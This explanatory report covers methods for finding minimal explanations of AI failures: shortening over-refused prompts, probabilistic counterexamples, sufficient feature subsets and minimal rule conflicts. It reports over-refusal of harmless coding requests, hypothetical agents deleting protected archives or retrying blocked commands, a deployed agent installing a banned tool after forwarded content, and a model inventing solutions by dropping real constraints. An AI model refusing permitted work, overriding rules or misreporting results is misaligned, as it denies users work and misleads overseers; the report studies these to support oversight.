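A trial on Aider, a coding assistant, gave similar results. With GPT-5 mini as its model, Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless software requests that DDOR had generated, and replacing the fragments repaired 121 of the refused requests.

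### When the fragment is no longer a sentence

Deleting words often leaves text that nobody would write, such as Zhou and colleagues' fragments "some questionable methods taxes?" and "creating a duplicate ethical?". They report that all 994 fragments they extracted with GPT-5 concerned safety topics, which suggests the reduction did not keep words at random. But the prompts came from OR-Bench, which consists of requests that sound dangerous, so most fragments would probably look safety-related anyway.

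An overseer can't tell from "creating a duplicate ethical?" what the user wanted, and the model may also be reacting to the odd wording.

Cutting larger units helps with both. *SkillReducer*, by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), shortens the descriptions that coding agents use to decide which "skill", or packaged set of instructions, to load. It uses the same algorithm, ddmin, but to preserve correct behaviour instead of a failure. A language model first splits each description into clauses that each express one idea, because single words rarely mean enough and sentences often contain several ideas. After ddmin removes the unnecessary clauses, the system shortens the rest and corrects the grammar.

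Gao and colleagues then check the polished text in the real coding agent, because ddmin used a faster simulation that could pass text that fails in the real agent. If the agent no longer loads the skill when it should, the system restores the deleted clause that helps most, up to three times. If that fails, it returns to the original description. The descriptions still shrank by 48% on average. Investigators can similarly restore enough words to make a reduced prompt readable, then rerun the failure test. The resulting prompt is no longer strictly minimal, but it is closer to what a user might send.

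### Short prompts may work on only one model

A minimal prompt can also depend on the model used to find it. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) reduced few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate, for translating programming requests into logical formulas. They used ddmin, keeping a deletion only if the model still gave the same formulas twice in a row. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, this removed 65% of the characters on average. Labels and logical expressions survived more often than explanations of how one example related to the next.

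Alfageeh and colleagues then gave each model the prompts they had shortened using the other models. At temperature 0, the prompt shortened using Llama-3.3-70B was about 29 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the other models scored below 50% with it on average. Qwen-2.5-32B's prompt, at about 63 tokens, produced no valid output on any other model. Gemma-2-9B's prompt was about 90 tokens long, and the other models reached 97% accuracy with it.

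The study used a single set of worked examples and two test inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks. Its results are still a good reason to keep the original failing prompt. If a developer replaces a model and the minimal prompt no longer causes the failure, the new model may still have the same fault but show it only with more of the original context.

### Shortening driving and robot scenarios

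Scenarios for machines that move are harder to cut than text because each event changes the situation for the next. If we remove an early passenger from a lift simulation, the lifts will be in different places when later passengers arrive. Valle and colleagues test a lift dispatcher on scenarios that can cover a full day and thousands of passengers, although only the events just before a bad decision may matter. They therefore start the reduction from a moment when the simulated building is in a stable state, which also avoids simulating the earlier part of the day again for every candidate. For their mobile robot, the equivalent is to cut a long route down to the stretch where it leaves its lane.

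Driving simulators also add randomness. Valle and colleagues cite measurements by Amini and colleagues in which up to 74% of the tests in some driving set-ups were seriously inconsistent between runs, so each candidate needs more than one run here too.

"Test reduction" can also mean reducing how much engineers have to rerun in regression testing, where they repeat old tests after changing the software. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the term this way. This kind of reduction doesn't explain any particular failure.

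### Counterexamples from exhaustive search

Delta debugging starts from one failing case and only removes things from it, so it can't find a shorter failure that works differently. Exhaustive search can find one if engineers have a formal model of the system with a limited number of states. For an AI agent, a state might record which files exist, which permissions the agent has and whether a person has approved its next action.

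Breadth-first search checks every state that the system can reach in one step, then every state it can reach in two, and so on until it finds a forbidden one. The run that led there is the shortest possible failing run, because the search has already covered all the shorter ones. This is the strongest grade of minimality, measured in steps. If the search covers every reachable state without finding a forbidden one, it proves that the model has no failing run, which delta debugging can't do.

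The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact added to the model, which limits how large a system this method can handle. Nobody can list the states of a large language model, so engineers usually have to assume that the agent might take any action its tools allow. The shortest counterexample then shows that the agent's permissions allow a series of actions that leads to the failure, but not that the agent is likely to take them.

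### The shortest run may not be the likeliest

If engineers can estimate how often the agent takes each step, they can also calculate the probability of each failing run by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Suppose that an agent can delete the archive in four ways:

| Run | What happens | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent deletes the archive straight away | 2 | 1% |
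| 2 | It trusts a stale note in its memory | 4 | 7% |
| 3 | It asks the user, gets no reply and goes ahead | 5 | 6% |
| 4 | It mistakes the archive for a spare copy | 6 | 4% |

Run 2, for example, might have four steps with probabilities of 70%, 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to 7%. Breadth-first search would return run 1, the least likely of the four runs. Blocking only that run would reduce the deletion rate from 18% to 17%.

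Which failing run is most useful depends on the rule the overseer has to enforce. If the agent must never delete the archive, any failing run proves a violation, and the shortest is the easiest to understand. But an engineer deciding what to fix first needs the most likely run.

When the requirement is a limit on how often failures happen, such as deletions in no more than 10% of runs, a counterexample is a set of failing runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. None of the four runs exceeds 10% by itself, so an auditor needs more than one. Runs 2 and 3 total 13%, and runs 2 and 4 total 11%, so either pair is a counterexample. Neither pair includes run 1, the shortest.

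Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum name these choices in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008). The most likely failing run is the "strongest evidence". A "minimum" counterexample has the fewest runs, here two. The "most indicative" counterexample is the minimum one with the highest total probability, here runs 2 and 3.

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) explains that finding the minimal counterexample is a shortest-path problem. The usual method gives each step a length of −ln p, where p is the step's probability. Adding lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely run is the shortest path. Run 2 has a length of 2.66, while run 1 has fewer steps but a length of 4.61. The algorithm lists paths from shortest to longest and stops when their total probability exceeds the limit.

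The ranking depends on estimates, and reliably telling a 7% run from a 6% run would take thousands of trials. With only a few dozen, it would be wiser to treat runs 2 and 3 as equally urgent.

Counterexamples of this kind can also become too long to read. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, a 2011 work on the same problem, notes that they are often infinite, and that many of their runs are very improbable or nearly identical. Loops often cause this. Suppose an agent keeps trying a delete command that the system usually blocks. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 9% chance of making the agent give up and a 90% chance of leading to another attempt. The total probability of deletion is 10%. To show that it exceeds 9%, an auditor would have to list 22 runs that differ only in the number of attempts.

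The remedy in the 2011 work is to group runs that follow a similar pattern. Here a single group, "the agent retries until the command gets through", accounts for the whole 10%, so one fix is to limit the agent to three attempts, which would reduce the probability of deletion to 2.7%.

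## Finding the parts of an input that are enough for the wrong output

Delta debugging shortens an input by deleting parts of it. This works for prompts and programs, but many AI systems take inputs of a fixed size. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and a credit model needs one for every field on the form. To test whether some parts of such an input are enough for the wrong output, investigators keep those parts and replace the rest. The quickest method is to fill the rest with a neutral value and run the network again. A more demanding method is to prove that the output stays the same whatever values the rest takes within a stated range.

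### Masking the rest of the input

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a masking method that finds "sufficient input subsets". The user chooses a confidence threshold, such as 99%, and a value to replace masked features. A subset is sufficient if the network still reaches the threshold for the same answer when every feature outside the subset is masked. Carter and colleagues mask each feature with its average over the data, because they found that zeros affected the predictions more.

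The search is called backward selection:

1. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one that lowers the confidence least.
2. Repeat until no feature is left, recording the order.
3. Put the features back in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored features are the first sufficient input subset.
4. Mask that subset and search the other features for another one. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold together.

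Step 2 continues to the end because the confidence can fall below the threshold and then recover as more features are removed. The resulting subset is one-removal minimal because removing its least important feature gives the next subset in the recorded order, whose confidence is below the threshold, and removing any other feature lowers the confidence at least as much.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives into a thin cable stretched across an aisle. It has a laser scanner, a camera, a sonar and an infrared sensor, each giving a reading from 0 (obstacle) to 1 (free). A network with a single neuron computes the score

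4 × laser + 3 × camera + 2 × sonar + 1 × infrared − 5

and the robot drives on if the score is above 0. No sensor picked up the cable, so all four readings were 1 and the score was 5.

Suppose the masking value is 0.5 and the threshold is a score of 2. Backward selection masks the infrared reading, then the sonar, the camera and the laser, and the score falls to 4.5, 3.5, 2 and 0 in turn. The laser reading alone reaches the threshold, so the first subset is {laser}. With the laser masked, the search finds {camera, sonar}, which scores 2.5. It then stops, because the one reading left, the infrared, scores 0.5 alone.

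However, {laser} doesn't guarantee that the robot drives on. If the other three sensors all reported an obstacle, the score would be −1 and the robot would stop. The masking test missed this because it used only one value for each of the other readings.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

The same group, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), applied this method to image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They tested three common convolutional network designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and deer. The subsets of pixels that kept a network at least 99% confident covered, on average, less than 5% of the image.

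They then used backward selection to pick the most important 5% of pixels in each test image, and blanked out the rest. The networks, which had been trained on full images, were about as accurate on these fragments as on the originals, while guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

| Network | Full images | 5% of pixels, by backward selection | 5% of pixels, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
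| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were even slightly more confident on the fragments than on the full images, by one to four percentage points on average.

People had difficulty classifying the same fragments. Four participants classified 100 images that the networks had got right with high confidence, first seeing 5% of the pixels, then 30% and 50%. At 5% they were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see the full images. Carter and colleagues think the participants did better than chance because of clues such as the colour blue, which suggests a ship, a bird or an aeroplane.

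Other networks did poorly on the fragments too. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy. On the same fragments, a second ResNet18 trained on the same data scored 25.8%, a ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and a VGG16 scored 27.5%. A sufficient input subset is therefore evidence about one trained network. Similarly, the shortened prompts in the previous section sometimes worked only on the model used to find them.

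The most important result for investigating failures is that the networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one, at every threshold tested. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images to begin with, so their confidence should have fallen below the threshold after fewer pixels were removed, leaving larger subsets. An unusually small subset may therefore be a warning sign that the answer is wrong.

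On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a network called Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the image to stay at least 90% confident. The pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. But some of the patterns came from the search method. A cluster along the bottom edge of the CIFAR-10 images was caused by how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels.

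Carter and colleagues call this behaviour overinterpretation: a network confidently assigns a class based on a region that contains nothing meaningful to people. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the rulers dermatologists place next to suspicious spots. Feng and colleagues had already used a similar technique on language models in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), and found that these models also relied on patterns with no sensible meaning.

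### A bad explanation or a bad model

Carter and colleagues argue that an explanation method may be working correctly even if it looks broken to an overseer, for example when it gives scattered sky pixels as the reason a network detected a traffic light. If the network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation has to show them. A method that favours sensible-looking regions would make the network seem more trustworthy than it is.

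The main objection is that masked images are unlike anything in the training data. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) describes this as a major problem for methods that keep some features and replace the others. A network trained only on whole photographs may behave erratically when 95% of the pixels are masked. The remaining pixels would then explain the network's answer on the masked image, but not necessarily on the original photograph.

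Carter and colleagues have evidence against this objection. They trained new networks only on the 5% fragments, so that mostly blank images were normal for them. On fragments of unseen images, these networks reached 92.5% to 95% accuracy, about the same as networks trained and tested on full images. Networks trained on random fragments reached only 50% to 54%. The selected pixels therefore carry information that generalises to new images.

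This isn't conclusive, because in the test images, too, the search picked the pixels that best supported the original network's prediction. The pattern of surviving pixels could reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to use the pattern without learning anything about ships or deer.

A second experiment supports the view that small subsets indicate a real weakness. Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks with a random 20% of the pixels blanked out. These networks needed larger subsets, and their accuracy rose by five to six percentage points on blurred or noisy images but fell by one to three points on clean ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks also increased both subset size and accuracy. Still, training with missing pixels might enlarge the subsets simply by making the networks more stable on masked images.

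For a particular incident, investigators can check a subset by filling the rest of the input with ordinary content instead of a mask. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tried this on explanations from Anchors, the sampling method mentioned earlier. They laid each explanation over other images from the same collection and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. After ten swaps, 85 of 100 explanations for handwritten digits and 72 of 100 for traffic signs still held. After 1,000 swaps, only 37 for digits and 15 for signs did. In one case, the network classified the part of an image that supposedly explained a "keep right" sign as "yield", with 99.92% confidence, when it was laid over a new background.

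### Proving that a set is enough

More swaps make a hidden exception less likely, but only a proof can rule one out. In symbols, let x be the original input, S the set of features to keep, and ε the distance that each other feature may move. S is sufficient if the network gives the same answer for every input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S
- |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other feature i

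Researchers call a minimal set of this kind an abductive explanation. To test a candidate set, they use a neural network verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a given region leads to a given kind of output or finds one that does. They use it to check whether any input that meets the two conditions gets a different answer. If the verifier proves that none does, the set is sufficient.

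One way to answer the query is to translate the network into equations and inequalities. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs or zero, whichever is larger. Each neuron gets a yes-or-no variable that records whether its output is positive. The method then adds constraints that fix the kept features at their original values and require a different answer. If the whole system has no solution, the kept features guarantee the original answer.

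The deletion loop from the file example can then find a subset-minimal set. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the wrong output is still guaranteed when that feature is free to vary. Suppose each of the robot's readings can vary over its full range, from 0 to 1. This check is then easy to do by hand, because the worst case is always that every free reading drops to 0.

| Reading to release | All readings that would be free | Lowest possible score | Decision |
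|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | Infrared | 4 | Release |
| Sonar | Infrared, sonar | 2 | Release |
| Camera | Infrared, sonar, camera | −1 | Keep fixed |
| Laser | Infrared, sonar, laser | −2 | Keep fixed |

The result is {laser, camera}. If both sensors miss an obstacle, the robot drives on even when the sonar and the infrared sensor detect it. An engineer would want to know this, and neither subset found by masking revealed it.

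As in the file example, a different order can give a different result. If the loop starts with the laser, it ends with the larger set {camera, sonar, infrared}.

When a check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample. At the camera step, this could be an input with the laser at 1 and the other three readings at 0, which makes the robot stop. Wu and colleagues point out that the loop therefore produces a counterexample for every feature it keeps, without extra computation. Each one is an input close to the original that gets a different answer.

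Sets found without proof often fail this stricter test. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues ran a verifier on explanations for 100 images from each of three collections. For the sufficient input subsets method, it confirmed 22% of the explanations for handwritten digits, none for CIFAR-10 and 6% for traffic signs. For Anchors, it confirmed 25%, 3% and 17%. The test is harsh on both methods because neither is designed to cover every possible input in the region.

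Dense sampling is not a safe substitute for a verifier. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced sample values. The resulting feature sets were smaller than the proven ones and took only five to seven seconds to find. But a verifier could confirm just 31% of them on one credit dataset and 25% on another, because the samples had missed narrow dips in the network's output.

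### Why the smallest set is so hard to find

For a ReLU network, finding an input that breaks a candidate set is NP-complete. Such an input can be checked by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case.

Finding the smallest set is harder still. To decide whether three pixels could be enough, we have to determine whether any set of three fixes the answer, however the other pixels change. There is no known quick way to confirm a proposed set, because that requires ruling out every input that keeps those pixels but changes the answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems with the form "there is a choice such that, for every response, something holds". Complete means that the problem is as hard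 as any in the class, and computer scientists widely believe that such problems are harder than any in NP. With masking, confirming a proposed set takes a single run of the network, so the problem is only NP-complete.

The same paper proves that, for an input with n features, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of about √n of the smallest is, in the worst case, as hard as finding the smallest set. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, √n is 28, so this guarantee would allow a set of 280 pixels when ten were enough.

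In practice, researchers settle for a subset-minimal set and try to choose a good order for the deletion loop. Wu and colleagues measure how much changing each pixel alone affects the network's confidence, then try to release the least influential pixels first. On handwritten digits, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for random orders, and took only 11% longer. On traffic signs, the difference was smaller, at 357 pixels compared with 384.

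For some networks, releasing the features from weakest to strongest leads to a smallest set. One example is a neural additive model, which passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, so features can't interact before the final sum. The robot's network is a simple case. Its readings can lower the score by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the reading that can lower it by only 1 is released first. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to rank the features of an additive model in this way, then find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the ranked list. This takes far fewer checks of the whole network than testing every feature.

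On three data sets from medicine and lending, they compared their method with the deletion loop, which ran in two different orders.

| Data | Smallest set | Loop in listed order | Loop with least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO home loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

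The new method was slower on the home-loan data, but an explanation with six features is much easier to use than one with 16. However, an engineer has to choose an additive model before anything goes wrong, because the method can't explain a failure in an ordinary network.

### Checking a simplified network first

For ordinary networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for each check by using abstraction and refinement. The program merges neurons that behave alike and calculates how much error this could introduce, so the simplified network gives a range for each class's score instead of a single number. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the candidate set is sufficient for both the simplified network and the original.

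If the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the answer changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the overlap came from the merging, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs and two classes. The network predicts class 2, with a score of 46 to 15 for class 1. The candidate explanation is the third input alone. When the program merges three hidden neurons into one, the score for class 1 is between 4 and 28 and the score for class 2 is between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the third input is enough. When the program merges only two of the neurons, the ranges narrow to 8–22 for class 1 and 37–55 for class 2. Class 2 now scores higher in every case, so the third input is enough for the prediction.

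The table gives average times for a complete explanation, and average sizes when the program had to stop early.

| Images | Time, original network | Time, with simplification | Time limit | Pixels at the limit, original network | Pixels at the limit, with simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 min | 20 min | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
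| Traffic signs | 6.5 h | 2.8 h | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

An explanation from an interrupted run is still sufficient, but it may contain pixels that the program had no time to test. A large set can therefore be a sign of a short time limit rather than a complicated decision.

Gomes and colleagues (2026) save time by first calculating rough limits on every neuron's output. This is fast and sometimes proves that a feature can be left out of the explanation. When it doesn't, they use the exact solver and give it the limits to simplify its work. This reduced the time by up to 89%, with the largest savings on larger networks.

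Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier has shown to be impossible. The verifier then skips those combinations in later, stricter queries about the same network. This nearly doubled the speed on one other verification task but did little for explanations. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts that the verifier could reuse. For those 70, the average explanation found within the time limit shrank from 849 features to 844.

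### An aircraft that steers by camera

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX, their version of the deletion loop, to a network that helps an aircraft stay on a taxiway. Software crops a picture from a camera on the right wing and reduces it to 27 by 54 grey pixels. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and uses these 1,458 values to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline. A controller then adjusts the aircraft's position. The network's average error on test images was 0.82 metres.

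Because the output is a distance instead of a class, a set of pixels counts as sufficient if the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance when the other pixels vary. Wu and colleagues let each of these change by up to 5%. The explanations mostly contained the expected features, the centreline and the more distant line at the edge, but some also included bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the network having to check where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. Similarly, with handwritten digits, they found that black background pixels helped to rule out other digits. An investigator who discarded "empty" regions as noise would miss part of the reason for the estimate.

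The pictures shown all have estimates within about 0.2 metres of the truth, but the method works the same way for a wrong estimate. If an aircraft drifted off the taxiway, the explanation could show whether the network had relied on the centreline or on something else, such as a crack or a shadow.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, would not compromise taxiing. The proof doesn't support this, because it covers only changes to the pixels outside the explanation while those inside stay exactly the same, and a change in the weather affects both. For each pixel kept after a completed check, there is a counterexample, a picture in which no pixel has changed by more than 5% but the estimate has moved beyond the tolerance. The estimate would have been proven safe against every change of that size only if the explanation had been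 empty.

### The range decides the size

The size of a proven explanation depends heavily on how far the other features may move. The robot's network shows why.

| How far other readings may fall from 1 | Smallest sufficient sets | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | The empty set | The robot drives on if every reading is at least 0.6 |
| 0.7 | {laser} or {camera} | It drives on if that reading is 1 and the others are at least 0.3 |
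| 1 | {laser, camera} or {laser, sonar} | It drives on if those two readings are 1, whatever the others are |

A narrower range gives a shorter explanation but a weaker guarantee. Someone who saw only the answer {laser} might think the robot ignores its other sensors, when it would stop if all three clearly detected an obstacle.

The same happens with images. For a handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that few pixels could vary if each could take any value. More could vary when changes were limited to 10%, and more still at 5%. At 1% all of them could, which left nothing in the explanation. They suggest showing the user a map of how much each pixel can change instead of choosing one range. The 844-feature explanations by Elsaleh and colleagues let the remaining features take any value. This gives a strong guarantee, but 844 separate features are too many for a person to take in.

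The range should therefore depend on which changes matter to the overseer. To find out whether the sonar can ever stop the robot, an engineer has to let its reading fall to 0. A small range is reasonable for sensor noise. But no limit on how much each pixel can change describes a person taking one step to the left, which changes a few pixels completely and leaves most unchanged.

### How large a network these proofs can handle

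Exact checks become much slower as networks grow. With a range of 3%, Wu and colleagues needed about two minutes to explain a taxiway picture on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and almost two and a half hours on a small convolutional network.

Wu and colleagues handled larger networks by using a faster check that can prove a set of pixels sufficient but is sometimes inconclusive. When it is inconclusive, the loop keeps the pixel being tested, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. For the small digit network, the faster check increased the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331 and reduced the time from 175 seconds to 106. With it, they could explain a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons in about two and a half hours per image.

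Verifiers have improved since then, but Bassan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these tools do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For the large language models that run AI agents, investigators must therefore rely on masking, sampling and repeated runs, which can find exceptions but can't prove that there are none.

### Training a network to give short reasons

Another option is to train the network to produce its own explanation, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* describes. The network outputs a prediction and a score for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the method replaces all the other features and runs the network again. It penalises wrong predictions, a second prediction that differs from the first, and long explanations.

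This also addresses the objection to masking, since partly replaced inputs appear throughout the network's training. The researchers tested the explanations with an attack, a search for changes to the other pixels that alter the answer. The table compares these explanations with sufficient input subsets from ordinary networks.

| Images | Size, trained network | Survived the attack | Size, sufficient input subsets | Survived the attack | Change in accuracy from the training |
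|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% of the image | 99% | 2.4% | 98% | +0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90% | 0.9% | 85% | −2.0 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 81% | 0.2% | 77% | −4.7 points |

The trained network gives its explanation almost instantly, while the masking search took more than four minutes per ImageNet picture. But surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because the attack may miss a change that alters the output. Almost one in five of the ImageNet explanations failed even this test.

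Results on text were similar. On SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the trained network's explanations covered 39% of the words. They preserved the answer in 96% of cases when a neutral token replaced the other words. Sufficient input subsets covered 13% of the words but preserved the answer in only 49% of cases.

The method doesn't help with an incident that has already happened, because retraining produces a different network, and the reasons for its outputs may not be the ones that led the old network to fail. Developers can use the method if they expect that someone will later have to explain the system's mistakes.

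### Explanations made of concepts

Even a correct set of pixels can be hard to interpret. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead look for minimal sets of concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They treat each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation of an image. They find these directions using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by translating between its representation and that of the network under study. They can then erase a concept from the representation and see whether the prediction changes.

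A set of concepts is sufficient if erasing any combination of the other concepts leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, "harbour" alone was enough for some images that a network classified as ships, and "forest" alone was enough for some that it classified as deer. An overseer can see from these concepts that the network may be recognising the background instead of the object, which would be much harder to tell from scattered pixels.

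With n other concepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations to erase, but Canizales and colleagues assume that the test is monotone, so a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough. They report experiments that support this assumption but don't prove it for every image. Erasing one concept can also weaken or strengthen others. The search can only find concepts on the list it starts with, so if a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers and "ruler" is not on the list, the explanation will have to use other concepts.

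## Finding the rules that conflict and listing every smallest explanation

An AI system sometimes breaks a rule because it can't follow all of its instructions at once. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful before asking for help and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. The software gave neither instruction priority. When forwarded content made the general instruction more prominent, the agent chose to act. *Arbiter* (2026) reports four direct contradictions in the standing instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The instructions told the agent to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, but the parts about committing code and opening pull requests told it to "NEVER use" that tool.

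The smallest explanation of such a failure is a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of rules or facts that can't all hold, but dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent. A correction is a set of rules or facts whose removal ends every conflict. Cores are the sufficient sets of earlier sections, and corrections are the preventing sets.

### Record 17

Suppose a company's agent manages its records under four rules, and three facts hold about record 17. The last column shows each line in logic for that record, with an arrow meaning "if … then".

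| Line | Rule or fact | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete records older than 30 days | old → deleted |
| 2 | Keep records under legal hold | hold → not deleted |
| 3 | Record 17 is 40 days old | old |
| 4 | Record 17 is under legal hold | hold |
| 5 | Log deletions | deleted → logged |
| 6 | Keep records of open cases | open → not deleted |
| 7 | Record 17 belongs to an open case | open |

A set of lines is satisfiable if we can mark "old", "hold", "open", "deleted" and "logged" as true or false so that every line in the set is true. The full set is unsatisfiable, and it has two minimal cores, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 6, 7}. Line 5 is in neither, because logging doesn't contribute to the conflict.

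A core explains why the agent had to break some rule, but not why it broke the one it did. If the agent deleted record 17, investigators still have to find out why it followed rule 1 instead of rules 2 and 6. For example, it may never have looked up the legal hold. If it still deletes the record after someone withdraws rule 1, the conflict wasn't the cause.

### Turning instructions into logic

Solvers, the programs that look for conflicts, can't work on free text. Someone has to formalise the instructions first, and a mistake at that stage can introduce a false conflict or hide a real one.

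Formalising a rule is easy when it depends on a date or a database field. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) separates such objective criteria from those that need judgement, such as whether a message is intended to cause harm, and reports gains from formal logic on objective policies. "Be resourceful" needs judgement. It contradicts the ban on installing the tool if an engineer formalises it as "install any tool that would help", but not if the engineer chooses "try every permitted option before asking". The solver's answer is correct for either version, but depends on how the engineer read the instruction.

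Language models can do the translation, with uneven results. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had Gemma 4 31B translate 77 constraint problems of seven kinds. Without any repairs, the solver then correctly solved every problem of six kinds, including seating plans and timetables, but none of the duty rosters. The rosters need rules that count across the whole schedule, such as how many people must work each day and how many shifts each person may take. A rule such as "no more than three deletions a day" is therefore worth checking after translation.

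Reading the core is a quick way to catch translation errors. In one of Sarkar's rosters, for six workers over five days, the core consisted of seven constraints, which were the staffing requirement for the last day and the six workers' shift limits. Given this list, the model identified that its staffing requirement was stricter than the original text and corrected it. Comparing rules two at a time, as *Arbiter* does, would miss this conflict, because any six of the seven constraints are compatible.

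Another approach is to write the rules in a formal language from the start. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses one that is close to English. For example, one rule for a care robot is "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". Across nine case studies, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers checked 233 such rules and found 62 problems, including conflicting, redundant and overly restrictive rules.

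### Finding one core

The deletion procedure from the file example also finds a minimal core, with "still in conflict" as the test.

| Line removed | Lines left | Still in conflict? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–7 | No | Put it back |
| 2 | 1, 3–7 | Yes | Leave it out |
| 3 | 1, 4–7 | No | Put it back |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5–7 | Yes | Leave it out |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6, 7 | Yes | Leave it out |
| 6 | 1, 3, 7 | No | Put it back |
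| 7 | 1, 3, 6 | No | Put it back |

The result is {1, 3, 6, 7}. Working from line 7 up to line 1 gives {1, 2, 3, 4}. One pass is enough because the test is monotone, meaning that adding a rule can never remove a conflict.

Many solvers can return a core themselves, but it may not be minimal. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses solver cores to find which of a language model's answers contradict each other, and requires only that the answers in a core can't all be true. It's worth running the deletion procedure on such a core before showing it to an overseer.

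Investigators also have to decide which lines the procedure may remove. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which always stay, from "soft" ones, which the procedure can remove. If the three facts about record 17 are hard, the cores shrink to {1, 2} and {1, 6}. These are easier to read and contain only rules that someone might rewrite. But they would not help if the fault were a wrong date in the database, because the procedure would never remove line 3.

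Sarkar also tested whether cores help a model that is trying to solve a problem. Fourteen of the 77 problems had no solution. When told only that the solver had found no solution, a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, made one up for 11 of the 14, typically by removing a genuine constraint. For example, it had to colour four points, all connected to one another, with three colours so that no connected points matched. It weakened that rule and gave two points the same colour. When also given a minimal core, it made up a solution to only one of the 14.

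Sarkar attributes this improvement to the core, but the feedback that contained it also told the model to leave its translation unchanged if the problem really was impossible. That instruction may account for some of the improvement. Gemma made up no solutions with either kind of feedback.

### Conflicts that appear only in some situations

Rules that are compatible in most situations can still leave a system with no acceptable action in others. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) study this problem in robots given high-level instructions. Instructions are unsatisfiable if the robot can't follow them under any circumstances. They are unrealisable if the robot could follow them in some circumstances, but its surroundings could prevent it from doing so.

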